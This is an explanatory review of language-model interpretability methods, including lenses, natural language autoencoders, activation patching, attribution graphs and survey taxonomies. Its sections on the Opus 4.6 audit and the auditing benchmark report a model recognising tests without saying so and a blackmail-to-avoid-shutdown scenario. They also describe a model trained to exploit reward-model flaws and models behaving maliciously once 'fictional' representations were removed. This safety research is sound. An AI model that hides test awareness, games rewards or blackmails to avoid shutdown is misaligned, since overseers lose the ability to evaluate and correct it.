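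$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation, the lens converts it with $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual output steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later.

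The J-lens calculation is close to gradient times input. If we ignore the normalisation step, the lens score for "Texas" is the activation multiplied by the average gradient of the "Texas" logit. Unlike gradient times input, which uses the gradient on the current prompt to score that prompt's tokens, the J-lens uses an average gradient from other prompts and scores every token in the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the activation's general effect on the output, so the lens can give "Texas" a high score at "Dallas" even if the model never writes "Texas" in response to this prompt.

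Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. This change in behaviour is evidence that the model used the information, which the list of words alone could not establish. A token-attribution heat map could have highlighted parts of the test scenario, but not an unspoken judgement that the scenario was fictional.

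The J-lens doesn't show which words led to that judgement. It displays single tokens, so a concept that takes several may appear only as a fragment, and a list of words doesn't show how they relate to each other. According to Barez and colleagues, its results on Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, treats the set of activations the lens can describe as only an approximation of the model's "cognitive space".

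Part of the noise in early layers came from the J-lens itself. *R-lens* computes the same average but applies rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, such as treating the normalisation factor as constant. Unlike AttnLRP, it leaves the attention calculation unchanged. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens didn't until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. A concept may therefore be present in an activation even if a lens doesn't show it.

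*R-lens* also tests whether models use the directions it finds. On 30 two-step questions, the experiment removed the direction for the unspoken middle step, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. Removing the R-lens direction from all layers lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. Removing the directions from only the first half of the layers gave the same result, except in two smaller models. On the smallest models, the R-lens found no more of the expected concepts than the J-lens did.

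Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented preliminary results for a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It divides each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens also uses relevance propagation and filters out meaningless tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

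### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, describe an activation in ordinary prose. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

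$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\Big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\Big],$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from the error by ordinary gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. They first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the fraction to about 0.3 to 0.4. The full training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

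This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. The initial training on summaries probably helped, since some early runs without it ended in garbled text.

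They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

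### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. A token-attribution method might have highlighted "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

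In another case, a tool gave the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate analysis of the model's internal steps supported this.

The audit also looked for signs of unspoken evaluation awareness, where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run it didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

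Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this more widely by generating descriptions for 50 random tokens from each conversation. They counted the model as aware of being tested if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the descriptions. The share of conversations counted this way exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

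These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would produce at least one in about 5% of conversations. The comparison with real use is more informative because it applies the same rule to both. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

Nobody can check the model's "true" belief, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they rewrote, although several differences were too small to be reliable. But on the blackmail test, the NLA measure showed less awareness than the model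 openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens covered little of a very long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

### The auditing benchmark

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model's training data included a made-up academic paper listing 52 such flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

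Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. They revealed individual quirks, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. NLAs also helped when the agent could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data, where a simple search quickly found the made-up paper.

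The success rate is still low, and the setup favoured the NLA in some ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. The NLA also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the made-up paper, although its own training data didn't include it. The researchers consider this realistic, since an auditor of a real model would also start from a copy of that model. They had also changed the earlier benchmark's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

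### False details and missing causes

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the prompt contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were correct more often than specific details, and that statements recurring at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only statements about the text, and a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Linear probes and SAEs have less capacity to do this.

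The amount of computation required also limits the method. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The reinforcement-learning stage for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

An NLA also doesn't show which words in the blackmail scenario made the model treat it as a test. Token attribution could help identify them if it were applied to an internal signal of evaluation awareness instead of the next word. DePass did something similar by tracing the output of a classifier for false information back to individual words in the prompt.

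## Circuits and attribution graphs, 2020 to 2026

A lens may find "Texas" in the activation at "Dallas", but a mechanistic explanation also has to identify which parts of the model put it there and which parts use it to produce "Austin". The basic experiment is to change one activation and measure the effect on the output. Later methods estimate thousands of such effects at once and connect them into a map of the computation.

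### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. For the Dallas prompt, it could work like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the target, such as the gap between the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento".
2. Run it on an altered prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at "is", with its value from the altered run. Let the later layers recompute as usual.
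4. Measure how much the target changes.

If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is its replacement and $F$ is the target, the effect is

$$\Delta = F(a') - F(a).$$

Suppose replacing one head's output lowers the gap from 4 to 1. The effect is −3, so the head carries information that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. Replacing the output of a head that responds equally to any city would have no effect, because both prompts contain a city. The result therefore depends on the altered prompt, much as a token score depends on its baseline.

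Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used an early form of this experiment in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in transformers. They found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

### How GPT-2 picks a name

The best-known circuit found with these methods helps GPT-2 Small choose between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit is 3.56 higher on average.

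Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes only what one head sends to chosen later parts of the model. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. They found three main steps:

1. Some heads detect at the second "John" that this name has appeared before.
2. Other heads pass this information to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
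3. "Name mover" heads at the last position attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three different names, and left the MLP layers unchanged. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit gap.

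But disabling all the name movers in the full model reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over. As with leave-one-out on a review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing a part can have little effect even when that part was responsible for most of the result.

A good circuit should also respond as the full model does when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently. Some sets produced a difference of up to 3.09 in the logit gap, or 87% of the original gap, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

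The circuit still led to a useful prediction. If the model avoids names that appear twice, mentioning Mary again should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a mention of John instead lowered the share from 0.7% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

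*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection between components and discarding it if the output barely changes. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17, it kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. On two tiny models built to run a known algorithm, it did badly when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

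### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculated that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

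$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

This is the same calculation as gradient times input with $a'$ as the baseline, except that the sign is reversed because patching moves from the actual activation to the baseline. If $a$ is the embedding of "Dallas" and $a'$ is the embedding of "Oakland", the result is a token-attribution score.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to connections between components. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates matched real patching poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and were typically about twice the true size. Even so, keeping the highest-scoring connections recovered known circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Choosing connections requires only a rough ranking, so errors in size may matter less than they seem. The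 known circuits were also imperfect because people had found them by hand.

Attribution patching fails where gradients poorly approximate the effect of a patch, as when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and scores "Dallas" 6 higher than the other, which gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.998. If patching lowers the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The gradient at the starting point gives an estimated change of −0.020, about 45 times too small.

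A neuron's direct and indirect effects can also cancel. If a neuron raises a logit by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, its total effect is 1. A gradient that overestimates the second effect by a quarter gives a total of 0, so the neuron is missing from the results.

Kramár and colleagues fixed the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. For the second, they repeated the backward pass many times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averaged the absolute values of the estimates. They recommend using the result as a filter and then checking the top candidates with real patching.

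Several other corrections use methods from token attribution. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a version by Hanna and colleagues that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. On 100 name-completion prompts, this raised the correlation with real patching for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP did better than attribution patching on all eight models tested, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

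Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function told them almost nothing about it. They added a second-order term,

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the target. For large changes, they split the move from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and corrected each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

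| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

The five-step correction works very well for names on most models but much less well for factual prompts, where it left errors of 32% to 64% across the five models tested. On Pythia-410M, a single step made the estimates far worse because the change in activation was too large for a second-order approximation. Integrated Gradients would have taken about 25 days on one GPU for each Llama task.

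Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used the fact that many estimates on the same prompt are wrong in the same direction. Their method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. If the sampled effects are typically 0.2 higher than their estimates, all the other estimates go up by 0.2. The method uses its remaining patching runs to check the largest estimates.

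On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to be similar across prompts of the same task. Corrections learned from earlier factual prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% relative to uncorrected attribution patching. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates of individual components' effects don't guarantee that the chosen components work together as a circuit.

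### From components to concepts

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them is unlikely to have a part that represents only "Texas". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built circuits from features instead. It used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but model a step of the computation by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, rather than only reconstructing an activation.

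In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

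JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and the use of many features.

Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Although Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, this much disagreement makes the replacement a poor guide to the original.

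They therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt by adding error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and by holding the original model's attention weights and normalisation factors constant. By construction, the adjusted model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

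An attribution graph is a map of this adjusted model for one prompt and one next token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input. This is gradient times input once more, but here it is exact, because everything between the two features is linear once attention and normalisation are constant. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and 0.5 from error nodes. Its input is 4.5, and about 11% of that has no explanation.

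The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label and group similar features by hand.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening features in that model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers.

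### The Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The main paths in the graph were:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, labelled "say a capital".
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", partly through features labelled "say Austin".

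The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped the "Texas" step. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model uses both routes.

The researchers then tested the paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the prompt with something other than a capital.

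In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for one state with those for another. They identified the "California" features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

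If the model had only memorised the sentence, this swap should not make it answer "Sacramento". Token scores can highlight "Dallas" and "capital", but they can't reveal the intermediate "Texas" step or distinguish it from memorisation. The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on the "Texas" step and how much on the shortcut. The interventions were also stronger than simply removing features, because the researchers pushed them to negative values that features don't normally take.

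The intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph and are weaker evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The method can also reveal steps at unremarkable tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the "grab it" couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features altered the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break. A heat map could have highlighted the line break but could not have shown that features for a planned rhyme were active there.

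Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases covered only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software that produces such graphs for smaller open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

### Attention and other gaps

Holding attention weights constant makes the edges exact, but the graph then leaves out why the model attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced the answer to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains very little. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show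 how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in July 2025. An attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the vector at the position that is looking and the vector at the position it looks at. If both vectors are sums of features, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $u_j$, the score splits into pairs:

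$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features at "Sally" from only the relevant heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features at the correct option, and interventions on those features supported this explanation.

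The extension explains the score at each position separately, but softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores at all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because other words have low scores, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The extension also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so its edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

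A graph also contains only active features, so it can miss a step in which the model suppresses a feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, known names switch off "can't answer" features. On unusual text, error nodes can dominate the graph almost entirely. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, couldn't trace why the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware.

Each graph also explains only one next token, so an answer of 200 tokens needs 200 graphs. If the model has already written "Texas", a graph for "Austin" can begin there and leave out the step from "Dallas", as can happen with token scores.

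### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers looking for the circuit behind a task usually assume that there is only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using the name-completion task in GPT-2. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

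The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Both gave the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either set. Chen and colleagues then found 20 such sets. One had three connections, none of them essential, because the search still found good alternatives when any one of the three was excluded.

Chen and colleagues conclude that each set is one valid mechanism among several. They distinguish this from Wang and colleagues' backup heads, which take over only after damage. But a search that switches connections on and off may assemble a working circuit that the full model doesn't use. Without the first set, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still contained all but 96 connections of the second set. A circuit's success in isolation is therefore weak evidence that the complete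 model works the same way. The accuracy test is also lenient, since the right name only has to beat the wrong one. Requiring a circuit to match the size of the logit gap, before and after damage, might rule out some of the alternatives.

Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because their structure depends on the transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps made entirely of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues find the shorter graph easier to read, but acknowledge that it may hide steps the model takes. The number of steps in the Dallas graph could also change with a different transcoder. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence, because it happened in the original model.

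## How surveys have classified the methods, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who survey explanation methods describe token attribution in much the same way, as scoring each part of an input by how much it mattered to an output. But they disagree about whether attention weights count as attribution, and about how to separate attribution from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

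The early surveys covered natural language processing in general. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky et al., 2020) separated explanations of one prediction from explanations of a whole model, and counted attention among the ways to obtain token scores. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2022) sorted methods by the form of their explanations, such as token scores, training examples or written sentences. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 methods with a focus on faithfulness and sorted them into five groups, one of which included both deleting a word from the input and changing an activation inside the model. Later surveys usually put these two experiments in different chapters.

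### One prediction or the whole model

Zhao and colleagues (2023) placed token attribution among the local explanations, those of a single prediction. They divided it into four families:

- **Perturbation:** remove or change words and rerun the model, as leave-one-out does.
- **Gradients:** measure sensitivity, as gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do.
- **Surrogate models:** fit a simpler model, as LIME does. SHAP is also in this family.
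- **Decomposition:** divide the output among the inputs, as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does.

Zhao and colleagues gave attention its own branch, next to attribution. It includes plots of attention weights, as well as scores that combine attention with gradients. They said these combined scores generally do better than attention or gradients alone. They expected the dispute over attention to continue because researchers had no agreed way of evaluating explanations. They also warned that gradient methods and SHAP could require too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

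In this scheme, research on what a model's neurons and layers encode belongs to global explanation. The scheme therefore separates attribution, which explains a single prediction, from the study of internals, which explains the whole model.

Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, kept the distinction between local and global explanations and classed mechanistic interpretability as global. But much mechanistic work starts from single prompts. One of their examples, causal tracing, runs a model on a normal prompt, on a corrupted copy, and on the corrupted copy with one activation restored to its normal value. If restoring the activation brings back the right answer, that activation carried important information. The result applies to one prompt until researchers average it over many. The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt is also local, so this distinction doesn't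 separate token scores from mechanistic explanations.

Luo and Specia recognised three families of attribution. They moved LIME and SHAP to perturbation, which is reasonable because both methods delete words to get their data. Their third family, after gradients, is vector-based. It splits the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ into one part for each input token $k$,

$$x_i^\ell = \sum_k x_{i \Leftarrow k}^\ell,$$

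and uses the size of each part as that token's score. DePass, which came out a year later, also splits vectors in this way.

They classify attention rollout as vector-based attribution but put plots of attention weights in a separate category for the parts of a transformer layer. They cite Abnar and Zuidema's paper on rollout under both categories.

They wrote that attribution research was putting less emphasis on perturbation methods because of doubts about efficiency and reliability, but this soon became outdated. ReAGent, TokenSHAP, ContextCite and MExGen, which all remove or replace text, appeared in 2024.

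### Sorting by architecture

Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, organised the field by type of transformer. Besides encoders such as BERT and decoders such as Llama, they covered encoder-decoder models such as T5, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. They described 24 methods, two in each of these categories:

| Type of model | Kinds of explanation |
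|---|---|
| Encoder-only | token attribution, probes, probing without a trained classifier, attention |
| Decoder-only | token attribution, in-context learning, chain-of-thought prompting, mechanistic interpretability |
| Encoder-decoder | token attribution, probes, attention, self-explanation |

The argument for this arrangement is that the three types process text differently, so a method designed for one may need changes to work on another. Progressive Inference, for example, relies on a position in a decoder having no access to later tokens. If a decoder classifies reviews, a single run can therefore give a prediction after every token. If the probability of "positive" is 0.4 after "not" and 0.1 after "not good", then "good" scores −0.3. An encoder couldn't provide these intermediate predictions in one run because every position has access to the whole text.

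But most of the gaps in the table reflect what researchers have often done with each type of model more than what its architecture allows. The table doesn't list probes under decoder-only models, although researchers have used them on Llama and to detect sleeper agents. It also omits attention there, although ALTI-Logit uses it to explain GPT-2. It lists mechanistic interpretability only under decoder-only models, although amnesic probing intervenes on BERT's activations.

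The decoder-only branch also includes experiments that don't produce token scores or describe internal steps. In one, researchers gave models examples with reversed labels, which small models mostly ignored and larger ones followed. This result describes the models' behaviour but doesn't show how they processed the examples. Another entry, least-to-most prompting, has a model split a problem into simpler ones and solve them in turn. Palikhe and colleagues count the written steps as a form of explanation, although such steps can be plausible without being faithful, a distinction they discuss at length.

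### The case for a single framework

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, argued that attribution to inputs, to training data and to parts of a model all rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. A later version of the paper, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sorts methods from the three areas by technique. These are some of its examples:

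| Technique | Input tokens | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | occlusion | leave out an example and retrain | causal tracing, path patching |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First-order gradients | gradient times input | similarity of two examples' gradients | attribution patching |
| Second-order gradients | Integrated Hessians | influence functions | none |
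| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

Methods that score input words and methods that score training examples can be very similar. LIME fits a linear model that predicts a model's output from which words are present in the input, and datamodels fits one that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set. Both use the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

The empty cell is a good argument for the framework because it suggests a method that someone could build. In 2026, Zhang and Wang filled it by adding a second-order term to attribution patching.

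Methods that share a technique can still differ greatly in practice. Leaving out each of nine tokens takes nine extra runs of a model, while leaving out each of a million training examples means training the model a million times. The scheme also reduces mechanistic work to one score per component. It lists the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC as component attribution, but ACDC's main result is a set of connections between components. Scores alone could show that the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both matter for "Austin", but not that "Dallas" activates the first and "capital" the second.

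This scheme does not list attention weights as token scores, though attention heads can be components. It barely distinguishes attribution from mechanistic interpretability. Zhang (2025) used "component attribution" as another name for mechanistic interpretability in *Technical Deep Dive 1*, a tutorial session at the NeurIPS conference. *ExPLAIND*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, extends the idea by combining scores for model components and data with scores for individual training steps.

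### Five choices behind every score

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which covers only methods that explain one prediction by scoring its inputs. They argue that no such method is free of assumptions, and that five choices define what a score means. Here they are with possible settings for the Dallas prompt:

| Choice | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
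| Value function | What is the model's score when some tokens are absent? | the average logit of "Austin" with random words in the gaps |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | the same prompt with "Oakland" |
| Path | How does the input change from the reference to its actual value? | in a straight line between embeddings |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as nearby? | copies missing one or two words |
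| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | the logit of "Austin" |

The main example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½. With $(1, 0)$ as the reference, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the reference. Both results are correct for the reference used. But if the two inputs are always equal in real data, a method that evaluates the model at $(1, 0)$ is testing it on an input that never occurs.

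Because these choices determine the result, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes token scores. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher would have to state the target, the units (tokens or words), the baseline, the number of sampled runs and the method's known weaknesses. The researcher would also have to report a sanity check, at least one faithfulness test and at least one stability test.

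The framework works well for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, where changing one choice changes the result in a predictable way. It works less well for other methods. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge that for methods that delete words, the perturbation distribution and the value function are nearly the same choice. Their mathematical description of the space of all possible methods also includes only the first four choices, so LRP has no place in it.

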